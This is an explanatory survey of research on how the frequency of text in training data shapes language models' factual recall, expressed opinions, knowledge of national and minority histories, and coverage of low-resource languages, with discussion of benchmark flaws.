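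In another experiment, the researchers attributed biographies to invented newspapers. The model came to favour newspapers whose other biographies agreed with most of the texts about the same people. A model may therefore favour a common account both because it is repeated and because it appears in sources that usually agree with others.

### When one account is the better answer

ElephantBench gives equal weight to both accounts of a fact, even when one is false. Three questions in Pan and colleagues' public dataset ask where Barack Obama was born and accept answers such as Honolulu and Mombasa. A model that answers only Honolulu scores partial recall, even though it followed its instructions, which were to report disagreements between reputable sources.

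Other pairs do not conflict. The dataset treats Pittsburgh and Houston as competing accounts of which team drafted baseball player Mark Appel, but both teams drafted him, in different years. The death toll at Columbine High School is 13 or 15 depending on whether it includes the two gunmen.

Sometimes neither accepted answer is right. For Bolivia's 2014 presidential election, the dataset lists 5 October and December, but the vote took place on 12 October. The grader is not allowed to use outside knowledge, so a model that gives the correct date would probably be marked wrong.

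Other flaws make the test easier. One version of the Mother Teresa question mentions sources that "cite her baptism date as her true birthday", which reveals the reason for the disagreement. Ten of the first hundred or so questions ask for the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic. On one of these, 30 of the 32 models gave both accepted figures, so the repeats probably raise the scores. Because the test's flaws could shift scores in either direction, 52.4% is a rough estimate of how often the best model can report a real disagreement.

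Many of the subjects are also famous, which helps explain why the best models failed so rarely. In these cases, the second account is rare, but the fact itself is not. Most questions are about dates, ages, death tolls, prison terms or prices. A few concern disputes about events, such as whether the death of the American activist Rachel Corrie in Gaza was an accident or murder. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how models handle competing interpretations of history or differences in values.

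Training does not reliably remove false accounts either. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his program could have produced, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50% share.

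When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 44% to 49% across four model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, not to their being wrong. A popular myth, repeated in the same form on many pages, is more like a consistent false rule than a random error. Adding text to support every minority account could therefore teach models more myths as well as more neglected facts.

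## Whose opinions models express

Questions of judgement, such as whether the death penalty is wrong, have no documented answer to score a model against, but researchers can still ask whether frequency affects the opinions a model gives as it affects the facts it knows. The evidence suggests that pretraining text helps determine which way a model leans, while post-training does more to narrow the range of views it expresses.

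### From the corpus to the answer

A view's share of the corpus is the proportion of texts on a question that support it. This share can be very different from the probability the trained model gives the view when a user asks the question. Both can be very different from the proportion of answers users read that contain the view.

The probability a model gives to an opinion can differ from that opinion's share of the training text because the model also learns which opinions go with which kinds of text. A question worded like a newspaper column may elicit different opinions from one worded like a forum post.

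The answers can differ from the learned probabilities because of settings that the developer chooses. One of these is the temperature, T, which changes an option's probability from p to

p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

At a temperature of 1, the model picks options with the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures make it pick likely options more often, and close to 0 it always picks the most likely one.

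Suppose a corpus contains three views on a question, with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the model has learned exactly these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025 before rescaling. Dividing each by their sum, 0.665, leaves the rarest view with 0.4%. The last column shows how likely that view is to appear at least once in ten answers:

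| Setting | 80% view | 15% view | 5% view | 5% view in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Top-p sampling is a common rule for discarding unlikely options. It keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a set total, such as 90%. The first two views already make up 95%, so a 90% cutoff would always exclude the third, even at a temperature of 1.

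The example treats a view as a single choice, but a real model generates text one token at a time. It can word the same view in many ways, begin opposite arguments with the same words, or describe several views in one answer. This makes the effect of temperature on the opinions a real model expresses harder to calculate, though lower temperatures still favour the most common continuations.

### Putting survey questions to models

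The first large comparisons with human opinion date from 2023. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls to nine models. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score depends on how far probability would have to move along the scale of answers to turn one set of answers into the other:

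score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model answers "a fair amount", the distance is 1 and the score is 0.67. If the model answers "not at all", the score is 0.

Every demographic group's opinions were closer to the overall public's than any model's were. OpenAI's davinci, a model without post-training, had about the same similarity score with very conservative people (0.772) as with liberals (0.774). Both scores were lower for the later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and the drop was larger for very conservative people (to 0.661) than for liberals (to 0.721). On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people's answers were spread out.

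A model can score high on this test without understanding public opinion. The best match with every ideological group came from ada, one of the smallest models. A weak model can score well by spreading its probability over the options without interpreting the question, because people's answers are spread out too.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to 2,556 questions from international surveys. They found that an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians surveyed chose that answer. The amount of training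 on human feedback had no strong effect on which countries the model's answers resembled. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish also did not bring its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages.

Newer models still match some countries' opinions much better than others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested eight models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 with the United States, 0.79 with Egypt and, when questioned in English, 0.82 with China.

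Unlike the 2023 studies, this one found that asking in a country's own language improved the match. It did so in over 82% of 240 comparisons, and raised DeepSeek-R1's score with China to 0.85. The change may be due to better models or to a different method. Liu and colleagues asked each model to write out the percentage for every option, whereas the earlier researchers read the probabilities directly. A model may estimate a country's opinions accurately when asked for percentages and still give every user the same opinion in conversation.

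The amount of text from a country does not fully explain these scores. DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well, although neither country produces much of the world's online text. This may be partly because opinion in both countries is close to the international average. The average answer across all the countries would have matched opinion in Mongolia, Slovakia and Chile better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did.

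A model's country of origin is also a poor stand-in for its training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models rate political figures and finds that the ratings differ by language and region. But a developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages its model supports and its moderation rules, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

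### Does the training text cause the opinions?

The most direct way to test how training text affects the opinions a model expresses is to change the text. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, trained language models further on online news, television or radio. These models could predict how audiences of the same media answered US survey questions about COVID-19 and the economy, especially people who followed the media closely. The training changed the models, but their match with the audiences doesn't show that the media shaped the audiences' opinions, since people also choose media that suit the opinions they already hold.

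Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran an experiment with better controls. They took Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters that had read little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates
- a random sample of other Chinese web pages

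Each version then received the same kind of post-training in English. All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on random web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and described a "people's democracy".

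This is causal evidence that the content of pretraining text can change a model's stated opinions, but the effect may differ in size in commercial models. Those models were probably trained on much more Chinese text than Llama 2 was, and any state media in their training text is mixed in with everything else instead of coming in one block at the end of pretraining.

Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text, shared long passages with state-scripted or state-curated news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copies.

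The evidence from commercial models is weaker because outsiders cannot change the models' training text. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which language each answer was originally in. These raters judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These results fit the experiment, but they are correlations, and text that no government influenced may also differ between languages.

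### Auditing the political content of a corpus

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured political content in English text used to train three families of open models. They sampled documents and had two other language models label each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral. These are the results for five of the six collections:

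| Training text | Stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

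Right-leaning texts make up 36% of the documents with a political leaning in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, but only 14% of those in the example answers used for post-training. Post-training text is also less political overall. The true left-leaning shares may be even higher, because the labelling models tended to mistake left-leaning documents for neutral ones.

The researchers then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' own positions. They gave each model 72 versions of each of 239 statements from European voting guides and sampled 30 answers to each version. The average correlation between the documents' positions and the models' was 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already 0.92 before post-training and rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers.

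Ceron and colleagues stress that this is not causal evidence. Each correlation also rests on just eight issues. The four pretraining corpora they studied had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's positions would probably correlate well even with a corpus it wasn't trained on. The result is more useful as evidence of when a model's leanings appear, because Olmo 3 leaned the same way on these issues before and after post-training.

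### How post-training narrows the range

A model can keep the same leaning while expressing fewer views. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured when Olmo 3's answers lost variety, using the copies of the model that the Allen Institute published from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how different the answers were in meaning. All the models used the same temperature, so temperature cannot explain the differences between them.

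The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of the original variety when it learned from example answers and had 38% left at the end of post-training. The ordinary assistant version lost 38% when it learned from example answers and another 23% when it learned from preference pairs, and it ended with 34%. Models that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93%, so post-training does not have to remove most of the variety.

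The choice of training examples seems to strongly affect how much variety a model keeps. Two other language models wrote all of the reasoning version's examples, and its variety fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. The assistant version started from the same narrowed model but used examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of more sources.

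On tasks with checkable answers, part of the drop in variety came from models making fewer mistakes, so that part was no loss. Opinions cannot be checked this way. The reasoning version's answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted each other fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several viewpoints or only inconsistency.

A small calculation shows how training on preferences can turn a slight majority into near unanimity. A common method rewards answers according to how often raters prefer them. If 55% prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training then aims for

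new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

where β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. If the model began with even odds and β is 20, the new odds are about 55 to 1, and A appears 98% of the time. The old odds still count, so corpus frequency keeps some influence, but training can overwhelm it. With the same reward advantage over both rivals, the 5% view in the earlier example would rise to about 74%.

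In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested the effect of one-sided training. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable choices, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They trained copies of three models towards one side, then tested them on new questions. The models soon chose the trained side almost every time, including on topics left out of the training.

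The training also made the models worse at taking the other side on request. By the end, a Llama model almost never followed instructions for both sides of a question. It failed mostly because it could no longer tell which choice matched the view in the instructions, not because it refused to comply. After brief training in matching choices to views, its success on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, while it largely kept its trained preference. This quick recovery suggests that the neglected view was still stored but hard to retrieve, much like the stored facts that models cannot recall.

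This experiment is the clearest causal evidence that post-training can narrow the opinions a model expresses. However, it used a deliberately one-sided training signal, while commercial post-training combines many aims.

### How alike are finished models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made this narrowing widely known in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They scored how similar the answers were, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a single prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, even at a temperature of 1. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

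These numbers overstate how similar the ideas are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study included human answers for comparison. Humans also often compare time to a river, the image that appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors Schaeffer and colleagues collected.

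Telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Both studies tested finished models on mostly creative tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether post-training caused the repetition or whether political opinions are equally uniform.

Book reviews are closer to opinions. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, grouped sentences from human reviews of 100 books into aspects, such as praise for a plot or complaints about a character. They then sorted whole reviews into five perspectives per book, according to the mix of aspects in each. Finally, they checked how many of these groups appeared in reviews written by models, first with a plain prompt and then with a different invented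 persona for each review:

| Model | Aspects, plain | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |

A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini mentioned nearly every point that human readers mention, but combined the points in much the same way each time. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 helped these three models less than personas did.

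Missing text is probably not the whole explanation. Majer and colleagues estimate that one corpus used to train OLMo 2 contains about 150,000 reviews from Goodreads, the site their human reviews came from, and 77 of the 100 books appear in it. But a model may not learn a review that is in its training data, as the tests of rare facts showed. The study also did not compare models before and after post-training. Because the researchers defined the five perspectives from human reviews, a shared machine style could put generated reviews in the same group even when their judgements differ.

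### Should a model copy the shares in its corpus?

A corpus is a poor record of what people believe because it overrepresents those who publish a lot, and governments can add to it at will. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. A model that faithfully reproduced such a corpus would present the views of those who publish the most as public opinion.

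Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that matched human opinion exactly would not solve the problem either, because it would also reproduce human prejudice. Giving every view equal space has the same fault, and Ceron and colleagues point out that this could mean giving space to defenses of Nazism. Expressing each view as often as people hold it also serves individual users badly. Someone who asks once would get a single view chosen at random, when an answer that sets out the main positions might be more useful.

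The reply is that developers cannot avoid choosing some mixture of views. If they reject the corpus shares and put nothing in their place, the reward decides, and it can turn a 55% majority of raters into 98% of answers. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers set a target for each relevant kind of question, independently of both the corpus and the reward. Training then settles between the target and the mixture that the reward alone would produce:

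new share ∝ (share under the reward alone)^(1−a) × (target share)^a

The parameter a sets how strongly the target mixture of views is enforced, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully enforced). If two views start at 98% and 2%, the target is an even split and a is 0.5, the result is 87.5% and 12.5%. Within each view, better-rated answers keep their advantage, so the model does not have to write worse arguments to represent a less favoured position. In two preliminary tests on a Llama model, the method moved the mixture of views closer to the target while the model still learned the rewarded behaviour.

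The target applies across many questions, so a model need not change its answer each time the same question is repeated. The target also need not give weight to every view in the corpus, which answers the objection about Nazism. But the dispute then becomes who sets the target, which Dierking and colleagues leave open. More modestly, Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the composition of their training text, so that outsiders can trace a model's leanings to their source.

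## National, regional and minority histories

Several recent tests compare language models' accuracy on the history of small countries, regions and minorities with their accuracy on the history most people learn at school. Models usually score lower on the less familiar material, although the best ones have nearly closed the gap on some school exams. Rarity in the training text is a plausible cause, but hardly any of the researchers counted how often that text covers these histories.

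### Expert questions about 600 past societies

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, an early test by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, turned about 36,000 entries from the Seshat Global History Databank into multiple-choice questions. Historians and research assistants have recorded features of more than 600 past societies in the databank, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each question names a society, a period and a feature such as writing. The model must choose whether the feature was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent, where "inferred" means scholars have only indirect evidence.

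"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could score 47% by always choosing it. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracy for each of the four answers, which gives such a model only 25%. In August 2024, seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46% (GPT-4-Turbo). GPT-4-Turbo had scored 95.8% on a standard set of high-school world history questions. It had difficulty with more than telling direct from indirect evidence, since it scored 60% on the questions whose answer was simply "present" or "absent", where guessing would have scored 50%. The benchmark's record at Stanford AIMS Lab lists only these seven models, so the results describe the models of 2024, not current ones.

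GPT-4-Turbo scored 49.2% on Latin America, 46.3% on Northern America, 44.4% on Europe, 42.6% on Sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0% on Oceania. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the low African scores reflect unbalanced training data, but they did not examine any training data. Frequency is also hard to reconcile with some of their results. GPT-4-Turbo scored lower on Europe than on Latin or Northern America, although historians have written a great deal about Europe. It also scored 55.3% on 8000 to 6000 BCE and only 38.7% on the period since 1500, which is far better documented. One possible reason is that a model can guess that a village in 7000 BCE had no coins without knowing anything about the village, while general knowledge helps less with societies in 1700 because they differed much more from one another.

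In Northern America, the test covers only Cahokia and the Finger Lakes, mostly before colonisation, so its questions on the region are partly a test of Native American history. GPT-4-Turbo did at least as well on them as on the questions about Europe. But the answers come from published scholarship, most of it in English, so a high score means that a model can reproduce the conclusions of archaeologists and historians. Those conclusions may differ from what the descendants of these societies say about their past.

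### National history in school exams

School exams make it possible to compare a country's own history with general history. Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages*, took 550 multiple-choice questions from Lithuanian history exams and translated them into eight other languages. One question asks in which language the Third Statute of Lithuania was written (the answer is Ruthenian). These are the results for five models on the English version, where the models' weaker command of smaller languages cannot explain the gap:

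| Model | Lithuanian history | General history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 66% |

Kostiuk and colleagues attribute the gap to training data centred on English, but they did not measure that data. Bad translation could also lower the scores, since native speakers approved only 77% of the translations they checked. But translation cannot explain the whole gap, because Qwen2.5 72B had a similar one on the original Lithuanian questions (74% and 87%). The questions about national history may also be harder, since examiners may expect pupils to know their own country's history in more detail. This is more difficult to rule out, as the study has no pupils' scores for comparing the two groups of questions.

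Newer models do very well on a similar exam in Poland. *Lost in Historical Time* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history papers of the Polish school-leaving exam from 2023 to 2025. The papers contain 112 short-answer questions as well as essays, and an experienced examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 96% overall, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. On the short-answer questions, these two models did about equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history.

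All eight models are closed, so the researchers could not count anything in the models' training text. They attribute failures on the hardest questions to poor historical reasoning rather than missing facts. One of these questions asks which of three documents is the oldest, and the models that failed it recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order. If the researchers are right, more text about Polish history would not necessarily help.

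High exam scores may not carry over to other tests. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five history benchmarks and finds that scores are much lower on global topics than on Western ones, and much lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

### Nine countries and thirteen French regions

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Know About My Nation* that some models knew more about India, China or Japan than about Germany or Spain, so Western countries are not always the best known. They collected 1,760 wars, leaders, monuments and national parks from nine countries, wrote four versions of a question about each, and translated them all into seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions.

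Accuracy often depended heavily on the kind of fact. In English, GPT-4 placed 96% of the monuments in the right part of the country but gave the right birth year for only 62% of the leaders. Some of this difference comes from the wrong options, which were other parts of the same country, chosen at random, for monuments but only five to ten years off for birth years. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia, so the test leaves out wars and leaders that appear only in sources in other languages. They discuss the mix of languages in the models' training data but did not count how often any of the facts appears there.

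A country's average can also hide differences between its regions. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica with 3,132 multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of them on history and heritage. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the original set, and another model screened the rest. The best of 32 open models answered about 76% correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95% correctly, though it may have benefited because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions.

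The 32 open models averaged 63.5% accuracy for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, and 51.7% for Centre-Val de Loire, the lowest of the 13 regions. The regions ranked in a similar order for French, European and general multilingual models. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues conclude that this ranking reflects how well the pretraining data covers each region.

The conclusion does not follow, because every model answered the same questions. If the questions about one region were harder, all three groups of models would do worse on it, whatever their training data contained. The topics did differ between regions. Demography, one of the topics the models knew least about, accounts for 21 of the 137 questions on Centre-Val de Loire but only one of the 107 on Corsica. Corsica had the second-highest score, 60.2%, although it has the fewest inhabitants of the 13 regions. Researchers could test the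 frequency explanation directly by counting the relevant facts in the public training data of some of the French models, such as Lucie.

### How much of a minority's writing a model has read

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) searched all of OLMo 2's public training data for every sentence in 20,686 documents from the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of speeches, letters, interviews, fiction and other texts from the early 1700s onwards. They counted a document as seen by the model if its sentences produced at least 100 exact matches. Only about 21% of the documents met this threshold.

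The documents that passed tend to be long and contain about half of all the text in the collection, so OLMo 2 did not necessarily miss 79% of Black writing. A short letter may also fail the rule because it has few sentences to match, while a long interview may pass because it contains common phrases such as "Yes, sir". The researchers chose the collection partly because much of it was hard to obtain, so it is not typical of Black writing. They also did not compare it with similar documents by white authors.

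The researchers then gave OLMo 2 the first 20 sentences of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents and compared its continuations with the real text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.301 for seen documents and 0.278 for unseen ones. This small difference could mean that the model remembers some of what it read, but the seen documents may simply be easier to predict. The test also measured similarity in wording, not knowledge of Black history.

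Direct evidence about minority histories is very limited. Models probably know less about Roma, Indigenous or Black history where little text covers it, but the evidence for this comes mostly from experiments with trivia questions, invented biographies and other rare facts. *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (2025) is more directly relevant. It asked models to judge how much oppression a person's ethnic group had faced, based on the person's own description of their ethnicity and country. The models did better in regions with well-documented histories, which the paper links to training data without measuring it. All the models tended to overestimate oppression, so poor knowledge of a group's past does not always lead a model to understate what happened to it.

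### Omission, blending and invention

A low score does not show which wrong answers a model gives. The best examples of these answers come from research on the Holocaust, one of the most thoroughly documented events in history, though many of its individual massacres are little known. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, draws on a 2023 study that gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard 74 prompts about the Holocaust in Ukraine. Current models may not make the same mistakes.

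The clearest case of omission comes from search engines. In image searches for "Holocaust", 60% to 80% of the top results showed one site, Auschwitz-Birkenau. A user who saw only these images would learn little about the people shot near their homes by the Nazis and their collaborators. A language model that always chose the most familiar example could leave the same gap, but the search results are not evidence that any model does.

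When the researchers asked Bard about the 1941 massacres in Liubar, a town in Ukraine, it mixed in details of the much better-known massacre at Babyn Yar in Kyiv. It also made false claims about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part. This resembles the overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. Makhortykh suggests that the cause is the larger amount of online text about the better-known events, but did not measure that amount. A model can also confuse two groups that share a name. In the study of historical oppression, some models took "Indian" in the United States to mean Indigenous when the person was South Asian.

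Language models can also invent historical events. ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis and their collaborators supposedly carried out campaigns of mass murder in rivers and lakes. No such campaigns took place. The phrase seems to be modelled on "Holocaust by bullets", historians' term for the mass shootings during the Holocaust. Bard also made up quotations from witnesses.

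Some researchers want to make deliberate use of models' ability to invent. Sui and colleagues picked 156 people from the unseen documents whose names appeared fewer than 100 times in OLMo 2's training data. They removed one event from a timeline of each person's life and asked models to suggest the missing event. With the best prompt, GPT-5's suggestions were close enough to the real event 59.7% of the time. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so GPT-5 may have read about some of these people. If it had not, the result shows that models can make good guesses about an undocumented life. Such guesses could help historians decide where to look, but a reader who took them for facts could not easily notice the mistake.

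A model can also get every fact right and still describe a group's past only as outsiders recorded it. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, point to accounts of colonialism that never mention the colonial states. For example, a reader who learns that a people "lost" its language, but not that a government banned it in schools, may blame the people for the loss. None of these studies documents a model relying only on outsiders' accounts, which would be hard to detect because an answer rarely reveals whose records it came from.

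### What frequency cannot explain

Some histories never reach a corpus because people passed them on by word of mouth, someone destroyed the records, or the records exist only on paper. Counting the documents in the corpus cannot measure these histories. A model has little or nothing to learn them from, and repeating the available documents more often would only strengthen the version they contain.

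The historian Saidiya Hartman makes a similar argument about the archives of slavery. She argues that violence and inequality determined whose lives were recorded, so historians who trust only well-documented accounts will keep leaving out the people missing from the archive. She responds by writing about what might have happened, within limits set by the surviving evidence, and being open about which parts are speculation. Sui and colleagues based their experiment on this method.

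Whether a gap in a model's knowledge counts as a failure depends on what users can reasonably expect the model to know. Liu and colleagues define erasure as giving a subject less emphasis than it would have in a better answer, one that does less to repeat past injustice. They judge an answer against the knowledge it should reflect, so a summary of a document cannot erase a massacre that the document never mentions. But people may expect a general chatbot to know histories written in languages it was never trained on, and in that case the missing training text is part of the problem. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that simplification can harm a culture, as omission can. Counting how often a model mentions a people would not detect simplification, because the model could mention them often but always tell the same story.

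The number of documents about an event also does not show which version of it a model is likely to give, even when many of them describe it from one side. A government's account of a massacre and a survivor's account each add one to the count. *Do LLMs Rewrite History* (2026) describes a dataset for testing how models handle disputed events, with a factual version and a revisionist version of each. No professional historians helped to build the dataset or judge the answers, and its makers acknowledge that some of the factual versions are open to dispute.

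The wording of a question can also bias the answer. Some of the Polish essay topics called for an argument against the statement in the question, but GPT-5.4 argued in favour of it two-thirds of the time. The marking scheme barely penalised this, as essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for the rest.

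## Languages with little text online

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little usable digital text compared with English. Some of these languages have few speakers, such as Greenlandic with roughly 60,000, but Bengali has about 285 million and also has little text. A fact that is common in English text may be rare or missing in a low-resource language, so researchers have to count its frequency separately in each language.

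### How unevenly the web covers languages

The size of the imbalance between languages online depends on whether websites or pages are counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that English was used on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish on 6.0% and German on 5.9%. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, reports that English accounts for 20.08% of pages, Chinese for 19.04%, Spanish for 7.70% and Hindi for 3.77%. On the most visited sites, however, Chinese falls to 2.77% of pages and Hindi to 0.75%, so a corpus built mainly from popular sites would contain much less of both.

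Much of the text used to train language models comes from the non-profit organisation Common Crawl, which says its data has "always been biased towards English". Its language statistics rely on a program that recognises only 160 of the world's roughly 6,000 languages. Even among those 160, most are scarce. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in one 2026 crawl. The number of speakers in the title is less reliable, because Keenable has speaker estimates for only seven of the languages. Neither Common Crawl nor Keenable measures the training text itself.

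A language can have many speakers but little text online. Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, report that nearly 4% of the world's people speak Bengali, but that it makes up less than 0.5% of web content. They also compare 30 billion Bengali tokens in a collection of Indian languages with about 2 trillion English tokens in another corpus, a ratio of 1 to 67. This ratio is only a rough guide because the corpora differ.

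A Bengali token also tends to carry less meaning than an English one. The usual tokenizers, designed mainly for the Latin alphabet, often break Bengali words into small fragments. In Roy and Roy's example, the error message "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali.

### Tracing 1,197 facts through twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed how a model learned the same facts in 12 languages. They used an early version of OLMo-7B because the Allen Institute had published the model's mostly English corpus, Dolma, and copies of the model from throughout pretraining. The 1,197 facts cover 12 relations, including capitals, continents, religions and places of birth.

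For each fact and language, the test works as follows:

1. The researchers count the documents in Dolma that contain both the subject and the object, written as they are in that language. For the capital of France in Chinese, they search for the Chinese names of France and Paris.
2. They show the model three sample questions with answers, then ask "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:" in the same language.
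3. The answer is correct if the model's next ten tokens contain the expected name.

The counts are less exact for languages that share an alphabet. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so both languages get the same count. Leaving out facts with identical spellings hardly changed the results. A search for exact names may also miss grammatical variants, such as the Russian *Frantsii* in "capital of France", whose dictionary form is *Frantsiya*.

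Recall in English reached about 80% after 50,000 training steps, or 209 billion tokens, and barely improved over the next 350,000 steps. Recall in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much lower, typically within the first 2,000 steps, while recall in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish kept improving for longer. Sharing a script with English seems to matter more than belonging to the same language family. Greek, which is distantly related to English but has its own alphabet, levelled off earlier than Turkish, which is unrelated but uses the Latin alphabet.

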